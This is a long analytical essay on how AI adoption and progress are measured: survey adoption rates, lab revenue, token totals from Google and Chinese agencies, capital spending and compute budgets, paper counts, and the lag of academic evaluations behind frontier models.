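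That rise of 1 percentage point does not show a slowdown from the previous rise of 1.5 points, because the earlier comparison covered a longer time. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) compares the first quarter with the whole second half of 2025, and the midpoints of those periods are four and a half months apart. The midpoints of the first and second quarters are three months apart. In both cases the rate rose by about a third of a point a month.

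Adoption rates differ even more for firms than for people. In Census figures, a shop with three employees counts as much as a national retailer. McKinsey's respondents include many people at large companies, which have gone furthest in using AI. Ramp's records include a firm that pays for a single subscription but miss one whose staff all use free accounts. Allen reports that about 41% of American workers used generative AI for work in November 2025, when only about 18% of firms had adopted AI. The share of workers is higher because large firms employ many of them and some employees use AI even though their employer hasn't adopted it. Allen also notes that the Census Bureau changed its method in late 2025. The adoption rate it measured had grown by 68% in the year to September, but a chart that spans the change would mix real growth with the effect of the new method.

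Company user counts are even harder to compare with these rates. Microsoft's estimate of 17.8% of roughly 5.3 billion people aged 15 to 64 implies about 940 million users for all AI products together, while Google counts 900 million monthly users for Gemini alone. Company counts include people outside that age range, may count a person with two accounts twice, and can include someone who visited only once that month. Adding Google's count to OpenAI's would double-count everyone who uses both products.

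Turning such a count into a national rate requires more assumptions. Epoch AI estimated that 7.4% of Americans used ChatGPT daily in March 2025. It multiplied ChatGPT's 160 million daily users by 15.7%, the American share of visits to the ChatGPT website, and divided by the US population of 340 million. If Americans visited the site more often than other users did, the true rate was lower.

### Free users and the frontier

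Most people who use AI don't use the best models. In April 2025, only about 5% of ChatGPT users had a paid subscription, according to Epoch AI. The rest mostly used free models such as GPT-4o, which were usually far behind the state of the art. When companies offered their best models for free, they tightly limited use. The number of paying users was growing, but their share of all users was probably falling.

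Developers who pay to build on a model switch much faster, and can often do so by changing a line of code. Epoch looked at OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many companies' models, and found that nearly all paid use of Anthropic's models moved to the newest one within two months. The pattern was less clear for Google. The older Gemini 2.0 Flash remained the most used Gemini model after several versions of Gemini 2.5 had come out, though its share fell from 100% to less than half within about a month.

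A new frontier model can change what developers use within weeks while most chatbot users keep using an older model. Conversely, when a company moves its free users from an old model to a better one it already sells, hundreds of millions of people get better answers, but frontier capability stays the same.

### Customers, use and price

Revenue is the product of three quantities:

revenue = customers × use per customer × price per unit of use

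A lab's revenue triples if its number of customers doubles, each customer uses three times as much, and the price per unit of use halves (2 × 3 × ½ = 3). Revenue also triples if the lab keeps the same model and price and signs up three times as many customers. With a flat subscription, monthly revenue is the number of customers times the monthly fee, so heavier use raises the lab's costs but not its revenue.

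| Part of revenue | How a better model can change it | What else changes it |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | More tasks become worth paying for | Sales staff, bundling with other software, entry into new countries |
| Use per customer | Customers hand over longer tasks | Server capacity, usage limits, staff learning to use the product |
| Price | A lab with a clear lead can charge more | Competition, cheaper chips, discounts, a new billing system |

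User numbers, adoption rates and revenue all respond to capability, but each also changes for unrelated reasons. One that is easy to overlook is server capacity. A lab that is short of chips has to ration use, so its revenue can jump when a new data center opens, even if it has released nothing new.

Revenue also depends on how customers are billed. Microsoft sells some AI products by the seat and charges for others by use. *Microsoft Q1 Earnings* (Millward, 2026) reports that the number of customers paying for Copilot by use grew by more than 75% in the quarter to September 2026. When a customer switches from a flat fee to paying by use, the same growth in use brings in more revenue.

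Labs usually publish annualized revenue, which is a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve. The most recent estimates in Stanford HAI's chart, which ends in early 2026, are $25 billion for OpenAI, $19 billion for Anthropic, $428 million for xAI and $400 million for Mistral AI. They come from company statements and press reports, and Stanford HAI treats them as rough. When sales are growing, annualized revenue is higher than the past year's actual revenue. A lab that grows 10% a month and reaches an annualized $12 billion has taken in about $7.5 billion over the past twelve months.

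Revenue leaves out the value of free use. Brynjolfsson and colleagues, whose study Stanford HAI summarizes, estimated this value by asking American users how much money they would accept to give up all generative AI tools for a month. Between 2025 and early 2026, the number of users rose from 95 million to 115 million and the average answer rose from $98 to $125, which raised the estimated yearly total from $112 billion to $172 billion. On a logarithmic scale, about 44% of that growth came from more users and 56% from more value per user. Stanford HAI thinks better models plausibly drove both, but people may also have found more uses for tools they already had. The median answer was only $11.40, so a minority who value AI highly account for most of the total.

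### AI's share of income and its rental price

Counting users and sales doesn't show how far AI has entered the production of other goods. *Is Software Eating the World?* (Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary paper for a National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) conference, proposes two measures of this. The researchers treat AI as capital, like machinery, that one part of the economy makes and the rest uses. The first measure, AI's income share, is the part of an industry's income that goes to AI capital. The second, its rental price, is what a firm pays to use a fixed amount of AI capital for a period. A fall in the rental price gives firms a reason to use more AI, so the researchers treat it as an early sign of diffusion.

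The income share is tricky to read because it can fall while AI spreads. In the paper's simplest model,

AI income ÷ wages is proportional to (wage rate ÷ rental price)^(σ − 1)

where σ measures how readily firms replace labor with capital when capital gets cheaper. For capital as a whole, Bontadini and colleagues estimate σ at 0.54, using data from before 2020 on nine industries in 12 countries. Suppose the same value holds for AI, and its rental price halves while wages stay the same. Firms would then use about 45% more AI per hour of labor, but at half the price, so AI's income would fall by 27% relative to wages. If σ were above 1, it would rise.

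National accounts also assign much of this income to the wrong industry. When a law firm pays for an AI model over the internet, statisticians treat the payment as an ordinary purchase, like electricity. The income is recorded at the AI company, and the law firm appears to use no AI capital. In American data up to 2024, most of the rise in the income share of software and computing equipment was in the software industry. Bontadini and colleagues added cloud payments back to other industries, which raised the share in those industries appreciably, but they could not separate payments for AI from payments for ordinary computing.

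The rental price here is what leading labs charged per token for 19 models from March 2023 to March 2026. It fell by 24.5% a year, though the margin of error includes a slight rise. Dividing each price by the model's ECI score to adjust for quality gives a fall of 38.5% a year. This adjusted price mixes capability with diffusion. If a lab launches a better model at the old price, the adjusted price drops that day, before any firm has used the model.

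Dividing by the ECI is also a mistake, because ratios between ECI scores are meaningless. The paper's scores look wrong too, since its price indices imply that GPT-5 scores 1.75 times as high as GPT-4, whereas Epoch's September 2026 scores give a ratio of 1.19. The unadjusted fall of 24.5% a year is therefore the safer figure, despite its wide margin of error.

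## Tokens served

A company that charges by the token has to count tokens to bill its customers, and some companies publish the total. Pichai calls tokens a "great proxy" for the scale of AI adoption. Token counts have a clear advantage over surveys because they come from machine records rather than people's memories. But they combine several kinds of text from several kinds of user, and the mixture changes over time.

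### What a total contains

A chatbot's input tokens come from the user's question, the company's standing instructions, any attached documents and the conversation so far. Its output tokens come from the visible reply and any hidden reasoning before it. The model usually processes the earlier conversation again with each new message, so the same sentence can be counted many times.

Agents, which work through a task in many steps without waiting for a person, reread far more. Suppose an agent starts with 10,000 tokens of instructions and files, and each step adds 1,000 tokens that it has to read again at every later step. Over 20 steps it reads 390,000 tokens, although the distinct text comes to only about 30,000. Over 40 steps it reads 1.18 million, about three times as many. Providers can reduce the computation needed for rereading by storing the model's earlier work on the text, which is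 called caching. Two companies with the same traffic will report different totals if only one of them counts the stored text.

Some requests come from features that run by default. More than 2.5 billion people a month see AI Overviews, the summaries that Google places above its search results, and a search can trigger the model even when the person wanted only a link. The Decoder's *Google boasts 1.3 quadrillion tokens each month* says that Google's token total probably includes images, video and audio, for which the company gives no separate figures.

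In May 2026, Google was processing 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month (a quadrillion is a thousand trillion). Its APIs, which let other companies' software send requests to a model, handled about 19 billion tokens a minute, or some 820 trillion a month, about a quarter of the total. Google's own programmers accounted for about 3%. The remaining 70% or so presumably came mostly from consumer products such as Search and the Gemini app.

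Such totals leave out tokens processed by models that people run on their own machines. Pichai (2026), in *Q2 2026 earnings call*, said that Gemma, Google's family of small open models, had been downloaded more than 900 million times. Google can count the downloads, but not the tokens the models then process.

### Google's series

Google has published its monthly token total several times since 2024. The May figures below come from Pichai's speech. The two figures from the second half of 2025 come from Google announcements collected by the investor Tunguz (2025), in *Is Token Consumption Growth Slowing Down?*, and by The Decoder.

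| Date | Tokens per month | Growth since the row above | Average added each month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2024 | 9.7 trillion | | |
| May 2025 | 480 trillion | × 49 | 39 trillion |
| July 2025 | 980 trillion | × 2.0 | 250 trillion |
| October 2025 | 1,300 trillion | × 1.3 | 107 trillion |
| May 2026 | 3,200 trillion | × 2.5 | 271 trillion |

The dates are approximate. The Decoder dates the 980 trillion figure to June 2025, while Tunguz dates it to July. With the earlier date, Google added 500 trillion in one month and then only 80 trillion a month until October, so moving one point by a few weeks greatly changes the apparent growth rate.

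A narrower series, covering only the APIs, extends past May 2026. Rijo reports in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (2026) that the APIs processed 7 billion tokens a minute in the third quarter of 2025, then 10, 16, 22 and nearly 32 billion in the following four quarters. The latest rate is almost 1.4 quadrillion tokens a month, slightly more than all of Google's products processed in October 2025. This series is easier to interpret than the company-wide total because it excludes Search, where Google decides how often the model runs.

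### China's daily total

China's National Data Administration publishes figures for the number of tokens served nationally per day. This number rose from 100 billion at the start of 2024 to more than 30 trillion at the end of June 2025, according to TechNode (2025). *Surge of 'tokens' signals fresh opportunities* (Cheng, 2026) gives the agency's next two figures as 100 trillion at the end of 2025 and more than 140 trillion in March 2026.

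After that, the sources disagree. TechNode's *China's daily AI token usage tops 500 trillion as compute demand grows* (2026) gives more than 500 trillion a day for June 2026. ITHome's *工信部赛迪研究院：我国人工智能推理数据量首超训练数据量* (2026) reports just over 175 trillion for the same month, citing a research institute under China's industry ministry. A rise from 140 to 175 trillion in three months would be slightly slower growth than in the previous quarter, while a rise to 500 trillion would more than triple the total.

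The estimate of 500 trillion tokens a day has more support than the estimate of 175 trillion. In July the National Bureau of Statistics (2026) described daily use as several hundred trillion, which is closer to the higher figure. JRJ's *国内Token日均消耗量2026年6月约500万亿，为2025年12月近4倍* (2026) cites another state research academy, which also found about 500 trillion. But that academy called this nearly four times the level of December 2025. That puts December above 125 trillion, while the National Data Administration had given 100 trillion. The institutes probably count different sets of services. If so, part of the rise from the National Data Administration's March figure to 500 trillion comes from a change of definition.

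The annual figure for 2025 raises a similar problem because it doesn't match the daily figures. CnTechPost's *China's 2025 AI token usage hits 21.1 quadrillion amid exponential growth* (2026) reports a total that averages 58 trillion tokens a day. Daily use was just over 1 trillion at the start of that year, about 30 trillion in the middle and 100 trillion at the end. Joining those points with straight lines gives an average of 40 trillion. China's use has clearly grown enormously since 2024, but these figures are too inconsistent to support a growth rate for any single quarter.

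### Users, tasks and tokens per task

Any token total is the product of three quantities:

tokens = users × tasks per user × tokens per task

Growth factors multiply, so their logarithms add:

ln(growth in tokens) = ln(growth in users) + ln(growth in tasks per user) + ln(growth in tokens per task)

In October 2024 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that the company's token volume had risen 50-fold since November 2023. Epoch AI estimates that the number of ChatGPT users grew 2.5 to 3 times over the same period, which implies that tokens per user rose about 17 to 20 times. On a logarithmic scale, user growth accounts for about a quarter of the total increase (0.92 to 1.10 out of 3.91, in natural logarithms).

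The other three quarters combine changes in tasks per user and tokens per task, and the announcement doesn't include enough information to separate them. Altman did not specify whether "token volume" meant input, output or both. ChatGPT's answers may have become longer, but hidden reasoning can explain little of the rise, since OpenAI had released its first reasoning models only weeks before. The total also includes use of other companies' software built on OpenAI's models, which doesn't require a ChatGPT account, though Epoch doubts that OpenAI's whole customer base grew much faster than ChatGPT's.

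A Pew Research Center survey found hardly any change between 2022 and 2024 in how often people said they interacted with language models, which makes it less likely that ordinary users asked more questions. Epoch found this surprising and was unsure how much weight to give it, partly because Gallup's polls show frequent use rising. If Pew is right, much of the growth per user came from longer texts or from a minority of heavy users and developers.

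### Better models can use more tokens or fewer

Of the three factors, tokens per task is the most closely related to capability, but a more capable model may use either more tokens or fewer. Reasoning models use more. The Decoder cites an analysis in which Gemini 2.5 Flash used about 17 times as many tokens per request as the previous version. Moving every customer to the new version would multiply a company's total by about 17, but the total would not show how much the answers had improved.

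Tokens per task can also rise without any improvement in capability. An agent that repeats a search uses more tokens than one that gets it right the first time. An application also uses more tokens than necessary if it gives the model a whole manual when one page would be enough.

A better model may need fewer tokens. Suppose the agent in the earlier example takes 40 steps because half of them are mistakes or repairs, and a new model does the same job in 20. The number of tokens it reads falls by two-thirds, from 1.18 million to 390,000. The customer may then give it three times as many jobs, which would bring the total back to roughly what it was.

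The number of tokens served can rise sharply from one model launch to the next. The Chinese technology company Tencent said that its Hunyuan 3 model received 68 times as many token calls in its first week as Hunyuan 2 had, according to TechNode. The increase reflects the model's quality, but also its price, its publicity and the growth of the whole market between the two launches.

Price also affects the number of tasks. Analysts at the consulting firm Bain, quoted in Fortune (2026), found that the cost of tokens halved between December 2024 and December 2025 while consumption grew by 450%, to 5.5 times its earlier level. Spending on tokens would then have risen to about 2.75 times its earlier level. Bain attributes this to companies moving to newer models instead of keeping the savings, and to agents using more tokens per query. Cheaper tokens can't fully explain the growth, however. In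 China, use multiplied even though the average price roughly doubled between the second half of 2025 and 2026, on the normalized scale that JRJ reports.

### Google's slowdown in late 2025

In the table, Google's monthly token total grew by about 250 trillion a month between May and July 2025, then by 107 trillion a month from July to October, 57% less. Someone who used tokens to measure progress in AI capability would have concluded that it had slowed sharply.

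Tunguz noticed the change at the time and offered four possible causes. Google might have limited free use to save money, or run short of data centers. The balance between its internal and external use might have changed. Or it might have found ways to do the same work with fewer tokens. None of the four involves weaker models, and the last would be a technical improvement.

The Decoder's account, in which reasoning models were the main source of growth, suggests another explanation. Moving a product to a reasoning model raises its tokens per request once. The total climbs quickly during the change, then grows only as fast as the number of requests. If Google's requests grew by 10% a month from May to October, a one-time rise of about 70% in tokens per request between May and July would be enough to produce both the doubling and the slowdown after it. Google has not published the number of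 requests, so this example shows only that a steady rise in use could have looked like a slowdown.

Capability growth did not slow over those months. The record on Epoch's index rose by about 11 points a year from o1 in December 2024 to GPT-5 in August 2025, then by about 12 points a year until Gemini 3 Pro in November. The second rate is uncertain because it covers only three months, but it is nothing like a fall of 57%. Google must have been developing Gemini 3 Pro during the months when its token growth slowed.

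Token growth picked up again over the following months, but this is no better evidence of faster progress. Pichai reported in *Q4 earnings call* that Gemini 3 Pro was processing three times as many tokens a day as Gemini 2.5 Pro, and that Google had cut the unit cost of serving Gemini by 78% over 2025. At that lower cost, the same budget pays for about 4.5 times as much use, whether or not the model has improved. In July 2026 Google still described itself as "supply constrained", so its totals also partly reflected how fast it could install chips.

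### Token use as a target at work

In early 2026, the habits of some companies' own staff also affected the number of tokens served. Michigan Public's *AI tokens could become the kilowatt-hour of the AI age* (2026), an NPR article, describes a period when technology workers used AI with few limits, a habit some called "tokenmaxxing". The bills grew quickly. By May, according to Pichai, many companies had already exceeded their token budgets for the year. Companies including Uber and Amazon then introduced controls, and a writer at The Information, a technology news site, named the new habit "tokenminimizing".

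Both habits make the token count a less reliable measure of useful work. An employee whose manager admires heavy AI use has a reason to start agents on jobs that nobody needs, and one with a strict budget has a reason to trim prompts or do small jobs by hand. The company's total can rise and then fall while its staff finish the same amount of work with the same models. The total may not follow the company's costs either. Pichai advised firms over budget to move most of their work to the cheaper Gemini 3.5 Flash, which would lower their bills without necessarily lowering the number of tokens.

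Governments could create the same incentive. Liu Liehong, head of China's National Data Administration, called token use a key indicator of the AI industry's ability to create value, CnTechPost reports. If officials judged companies or regions by token use, wasting tokens would improve a company's or region's results.

### Tokens as an economic statistic

Some economists nevertheless see tokens as a promising way to follow AI's spread through the economy. Token records show which model each customer used and are available almost at once, while surveys take months. NPR compares the token with the kilowatt-hour, the standard unit for measuring and selling electricity. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) goes further and treats the link between tokens and energy as physical, since generating each token requires computation that consumes electricity and gives off heat.

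NPR's main example is a working paper by Nicola Borri, Aleh Tsyvinski and Yukun Liu. They obtained anonymized records of 380 trillion tokens from the routing service OpenRouter, covering January 2024 to April 2026. They combined weekly growth in tokens, spending and active users into a single measure of AI consumption, the "AI Factor", and then estimated how strongly each company's share price moved with it.

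The shares that moved most closely with AI use later earned about 0.64 percentage points more per week than those that moved least closely with it. Investors seemed to expect gains well outside the technology industry, for companies such as airlines, banks and waste collectors. The effect was stronger in the United States and Europe than in China, and share prices responded most to the use of frontier models.

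A gap of 0.64 points a week adds up to more than 30 points a year, which is very large for a pattern in share prices. The data cover little more than two years, so a few unusually successful companies could account for much of the gap. OpenRouter handles only about 2% of the world's AI use, and its customers are mostly skilled, heavy users who compare prices. The paper also measures what investors expect from AI, which may differ from what AI does for these companies. It does avoid one weakness of the published totals by combining tokens with spending and the number of active users.

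A kilowatt-hour is the same amount of energy wherever someone buys it, but a token from a large model takes far more computation than one from a small model, which weakens the comparison with electricity. Prices differ accordingly. On JRJ's normalized scale, Chinese services charged an average of 13.46 yuan in 2026, while typical foreign models released that year charged about 117.8 yuan, almost nine times as much. A national total that combines cheap and expensive tokens can rise simply because customers switch to cheaper models and use more tokens.

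Totals are also a poor measure of how widely AI has spread, because a few customers can account for a large share of the tokens. By July 2026 nearly 500 Google Cloud customers had each processed more than 1 trillion tokens in a year. One such customer uses at least as many tokens as about 270,000 people who each use 10,000 a day. An economist measuring diffusion therefore needs to know both the total and how it is distributed among customers.

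Whether the extra tokens are worth their cost is a separate research question. Stanford professor Christopher Potts studies "tokenflation", the possibility that token use is growing faster than the measurable value it produces, and discussed it in TWIML AI's *Do AI Tokenomics Matter More Than Model Benchmarks?* (2026). To answer the question, researchers need a record of what the tokens accomplished, such as working software or resolved customer complaints, and billing data don't include one.

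## Investment, computing power and papers

Investment and computing power are input measures, because companies pay for chips and research before they have a working model, whether or not the research succeeds. They can count users, revenue and tokens only once they have that model. Papers are an output of research, but a paper count measures how active the field is, since a better training method counts the same as a result that nobody ever uses.

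### What the investment totals include

The best-known investment figure is the capital spending of the largest cloud companies, meaning what they pay for long-lived assets such as buildings, chips and power equipment. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. The companies expect to spend $720 billion to $740 billion over the whole year. In October Microsoft lowered its forecast by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity, so the spending figures depend on construction schedules as well as plans.

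Some of this money goes to things other than AI, such as Amazon's warehouses, and the figure leaves out private companies and firms outside the United States. Goldman Sachs' *Global AI Investment Is Forecast to Exceed $1 Trillion in 2026* (2026) adjusts for both problems. The bank's economists subtract what the large cloud companies spent in 2022 and treat everything above that level as AI spending. They then add other companies, in the US and abroad, and where possible remove leases to avoid counting the same hardware twice. They estimate about $1 trillion of AI investment worldwide in 2026, including $581 billion in the United States. The subtraction is crude, because any increase in Amazon's warehouse spending since 2022 counts as AI. But two other methods, one based on company profits and the other on government and trade data, give almost the same total.

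Funding for AI companies is measured separately from capital spending. Investors put $344.7 billion into private AI companies in 2025, more than twice as much as in 2024, according to Stanford HAI. Its wider total for corporate investment, $581.7 billion, is similar to Goldman's American figure only by coincidence. That total includes about $214 billion of mergers and acquisitions, in which a buyer pays a company's owners and may not buy any new chips. Funding and capital spending also overlap, because if investors give money to OpenAI, which pays a cloud company, which buys chips, the same dollars are counted in both.

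Corporate investment in AI fell between 2021 and 2023 while capability rose. Stanford HAI's total dropped 44%, from $361 billion to $201 billion. ChatGPT came out in November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023, so anyone judging AI progress by investment would have reported a slump just as language models became good enough for a mass market. Funding for technology companies of all kinds also fell in that period as interest rates rose.

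Announced commitments are even further from current activity. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Anthropic's prospectus for its stock market listing showed commitments of $542 billion to $567 billion for future computing and infrastructure. Some of the contracts last 20 years. An amended filing in November put total commitments at about $895 billion, according to the research firm Sacra, but only $69.8 billion of that was due within 12 months. A chart that adds up such announcements therefore includes chips that nobody has made yet.

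### How a lab divides its computing power

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used about 10% to 15% of the world's working AI computing power at the end of 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs inside Google and Meta together probably used less than half. Data center totals therefore don't measure spending on frontier research.

A lab uses computing power mainly for development work, final training runs and inference. Development work includes experiments, generating artificial training data, and training models that the lab never releases. The final training run produces the model that the lab releases, and inference serves customers. The best-documented case is OpenAI in 2024. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that the company spent about $5 billion on computing for research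 and development, of which 9.6% went to the final runs of released models. Press reports collected by Epoch AI put its spending on inference at $1.8 billion. For 2025, Stanford HAI's chart gives about $8.3 billion for research and development and $8 billion for inference.

| OpenAI's computing costs | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Final training runs | $0.5 billion (7%) | $0.8 billion (5%), if their share of R&D stayed the same |
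| Experiments and other research | $4.5 billion (66%) | $7.5 billion (46%), on the same assumption |
| Serving customers | $1.8 billion (26%) | $8.0 billion (49%) |
| Total | $6.8 billion | $16.3 billion |

The total grew 2.4-fold, but about two-thirds of the increase went to serving customers. Spending on research and development grew only 1.7-fold. Someone who saw just the total would have greatly overestimated how fast OpenAI was expanding its research.

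The 2024 figures are less certain than they look. Press reports gave $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, but the research figure was a cost spread over several years, which is probably why Denain and Wu's estimate for research is higher. Their 9.6% is the final runs' share of spending, but those runs' share of computation was probably higher, because experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do.

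Other companies divide their spending differently. Final runs took 12.3% of research computing costs at the Chinese company Z.ai and 22.6% at its competitor MiniMax. A company that copies methods from the leaders should need fewer experiments, which fits MiniMax's figure but not Z.ai's. Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training its models in 2025 and about $2.7 billion on inference, according to Epoch AI. The inference figure is deduced from a reported gross margin of 40% on revenue of $4.5 billion, which leaves 60% for the cost of serving customers.

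For 2026, the public mainly has a combined figure for compute and infrastructure costs. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) compares that cost for the first half of the year with $2.334 billion in the first half of 2025. The cost nearly quadrupled while revenue grew 14-fold, which suggests that inference took a growing share, but the combined figure can't confirm this. Price changes further complicate the comparison. Anthropic's revenue fell relative to its computing costs in the third quarter, and Sacra reports that the company mainly blamed $5 billion of short-term capacity bought at higher prices.

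### Training compute and effective compute

Researchers often avoid the problem of prices by counting calculations. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that a computer performs to train a model. An outsider can estimate it by multiplying the number of chips, their top speed, the share of that speed they achieve in practice and the length of the run. Denain and Wu use the same relationship to turn operations into money:

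cost = operations ÷ (top speed per second × share achieved × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

A training run of 10²⁵ operations on Nvidia's H800 chips, each of which can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, takes about 11 million chip-hours if the chips average 25% of their top speed. At $2.25 per chip-hour, the run costs about $25 million. Denain and Wu consider speeds from 15% to 35% of the maximum and prices from $1.50 to $3 plausible for the main stages of training, so the same run could cost from $12 million to $56 million.

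Electrical power is an equally rough guide. OpenAI's computers drew about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts two years later, a nine- to tenfold rise. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that their computing capacity rose about 17-fold, because newer chips do more computation per watt.

Better algorithms also let a lab get more from each operation. Costa describes algorithmic efficiency as the amount of resources needed to reach a fixed level of performance. If a new method reaches the same score as an old one with a third of the operations, it is three times as efficient. Effective compute combines the two:

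effective compute = training compute × algorithmic efficiency

Suppose training compute grows fourfold each year and efficiency threefold. Effective compute then grows 12-fold a year, or about 249,000-fold in five years. If efficiency stops improving at the start, effective compute grows only 1,024-fold in five years, and a forecast that assumed continued efficiency gains is too high by a factor of 243.

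Forecasting capability from effective compute also requires a scaling relation, a formula that links computing power to performance. Suppose that every tenfold increase in effective compute adds the same number of points to a capability index. Growth of 12-fold a year amounts to 1.08 tenfold increases a year, and fourfold growth amounts to 0.60. If efficiency gains stopped and growth fell from 12-fold to fourfold, the index would rise 44% more slowly, even though training compute would grow as fast as before.

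The relation between computing budget and performance can change when researchers find a new way to use the same model. In an older forecast by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, raising the computing budget from $10 million to $100 million increased the share of AI-written programs that passed their tests from about 65% to 75%. The same trend implied about 80% for $1 billion and 90% for $1 trillion. The record pass rates were already higher than those numbers because users had found cleverer ways to apply existing models.

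GPT-5 is a more recent exception. It used less training compute than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't*, yet it scores 12.4 points higher on the ECI. OpenAI had found that the stages after pretraining could bring large gains, but Epoch thinks scaling up those stages would have taken more time than OpenAI could spare in a competitive market. OpenAI's spending on research computing still rose in 2025, so the total computing power behind GPT-5, including experiments, was probably higher than for GPT-4.5.

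Effective compute would count GPT-5's better training as a gain in efficiency, but only after someone had tested the model. Since researchers calculate efficiency from performance, effective compute includes part of what a forecaster wants to predict. It describes past progress well, but its future values depend on algorithms that nobody has invented yet.

Efficiency also matters after training. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Counting chips would not capture the difference, a factor of about 1.8.

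### Missing compute figures

Testing a scaling relation on frontier models requires both the training compute and the capability of the same systems. Few systems have public figures for both. Costa's August 2026 audit covered 62 systems, of which 27 were closed, meaning their developers keep the weights private. Closed systems include most of the leading models. Nineteen of the 27 had no public compute estimate, including all of those from 2026. All 35 open-weight systems had an estimate, but METR had not measured a time horizon for any of them.

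Only seven of the 62 systems had both a compute estimate and a time horizon. These seven come from a narrow period, and newer models differ from older ones in their algorithms and data as well as their compute. Even if a line through the seven points looks smooth, Costa therefore does not treat it as a stable law.

Filling in missing compute figures with an average would make the data less reliable, because whether a company publishes its compute depends on which company it is, when it released the model and whether it shares the weights. The open models with known compute may be poor guides to closed models that cost far more to train. Estimates of a company's total computing capacity, like Epoch's, help fill the gap, but they can't be used to work out how much of that capacity went into any one model.

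### What a paper count can show

Papers are easier to count than operations, and their number has grown a lot. Researchers published nearly 20,000 AI papers in 2016, according to the World Economic Forum (2017). In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) searched the research database OpenAlex for papers on large language models alone and found 112,303 from January 2022 to April 2026, or about 26,000 a year. The two counts use different databases and search terms, so they don't give a reliable growth rate. Many papers that match a keyword are also about something else.

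AI can also increase the number of papers without increasing the number of discoveries. A researcher who used to finish two papers a year might now finish four because a model drafts the text. Submissions to conferences rise first, because anyone can submit a paper but a conference has room to accept only so many. A jump in submissions could therefore come from more researchers, faster writing or weaker papers. AI can do real research too, so some of the extra papers may contain discoveries, but the total doesn't show how many.

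A paper count can't show whether ideas are getting harder to find. Suppose a field makes ten important advances a year and publishes 20,000 papers. If each advance comes to need twice as much research, the field can publish 40,000 papers a year and still make ten advances, or publish 20,000 and make five. Research is half as productive in both cases, but a forecaster needs a separate record of the advances to see that.

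### Old models in new papers

Papers that test AI systems contain capability results, but their usefulness for tracking progress depends partly on how close the tested models were to the frontier. Gringras and Salahshoor measured this gap. They used an automated classifier to find 18,574 papers that evaluate language models in fields such as medicine, law, education and coding, then compared the tested models' ECI scores with that of the best model publicly available at the time of the test.

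The median gap was 10.45 points across the 12,668 papers for which one could be calculated. That is almost exactly the difference between o1 and Gemini 3 Pro, and equals about nine months of progress at the recent rate of 14 points a year.

The size of the gap depends heavily on test dates, which most papers leave out. Gringras and Salahshoor found test dates in only 18.4% of the papers whose full text they examined, and had to estimate the rest. If an estimated date is too late, the comparison uses a frontier model that did not exist during the test and overstates the gap. Among 746 papers with a stated date and a scored model, the median gap was only 3.52 points, or about three months. Authors who report their dates may also take more care to test recent models, so the figure for all papers could well be higher. Academic tests clearly lag behind the frontier, but estimates of the lag differ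 by a factor of three.

The gap also grew by about 4 points a year, probably in part because progress at the labs sped up. Even if researchers' delay stayed at nine months, the gap would grow from 4.5 points when the frontier rises by 6 points a year to 10.5 points when it rises by 14.

Publication delays explain only part of the lag. Researchers also often test a cheaper model when a stronger one from the same family is available, such as GPT-4o mini instead of GPT-4o. They also leave important settings out of their papers. Among papers on reasoning models, only 21.2% of the full texts disclosed whether the reasoning mode was on or off.

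Readers can miss this because an estimated 52.5% of abstracts state their conclusions about "AI" in general rather than the models tested. Gringras and Salahshoor give the hypothetical example of a study in which GPT-4o mini, without reasoning or tools, does badly at diagnosis. The abstract reports that language models fail at clinical diagnosis, and a newspaper shortens this to "AI fails". A better model might fail too. Gringras and Salahshoor did not repeat any of the tests with frontier models, so their audit shows how old the evidence is but not how many of its conclusions are wrong.

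### The AI Vibrancy Index

Stanford HAI's *The 2017 AI Index Report* (2017) combined the number of AI papers, enrollment in AI courses and venture capital for AI startups into a single AI Vibrancy Index. The report describes the index as an exploratory measure of the field's "liveliness". None of its three components measures how well AI systems perform or how many people use them.

VentureBeat (2017) noted slight declines in venture investment and the Vibrancy Index among the report's otherwise rising charts. A fall in one component can pull down an index even if the others rise. Suppose an index gives equal weight to three series that all start at 100. If papers and enrollment each rise by 5% and funding falls by 15%, the index falls to 98.3. A reader who sees only that number could conclude that the field had stalled, even though more people were studying AI and publishing research on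 it.

Technical progress continued through the dip. Stanford News, announcing the same report, described significant improvements in AI's ability to mimic human performance, and VentureBeat mentioned computer vision that could identify skin cancer as well as a panel of doctors. The report came out before the end of 2017, so its last full year of funding data was 2016 at the latest. In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. A Google team's June 2017 paper introducing the transformer counts the same as any other in a tally of AI papers, even though later language models such as GPT-4 were built on that design.

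## Where use and capability mix

A lab's inference spending can go toward handling more tasks, which increases use, or toward working longer on each task, which can change what AI is able to do. Fogelson and colleagues treat these as separate questions.

### Score curves

A score curve, s(x), gives a system's performance on a task as a function of the expenditure x, which can be in dollars, tokens or hours. A better model has a different curve, usually a higher one. A bigger budget moves the same model further along its own curve. In this invented example, each model has two budgets:

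| | $1 per task | $100 per task |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 40% | 60% |
| New model | 60% | 75% |

A lab that reports a rise in a benchmark score from 40% to 60% may have trained a better model, or it may have run the old one with 100 times as much compute. Readers can't tell which unless the lab reports how much compute it used for each score.

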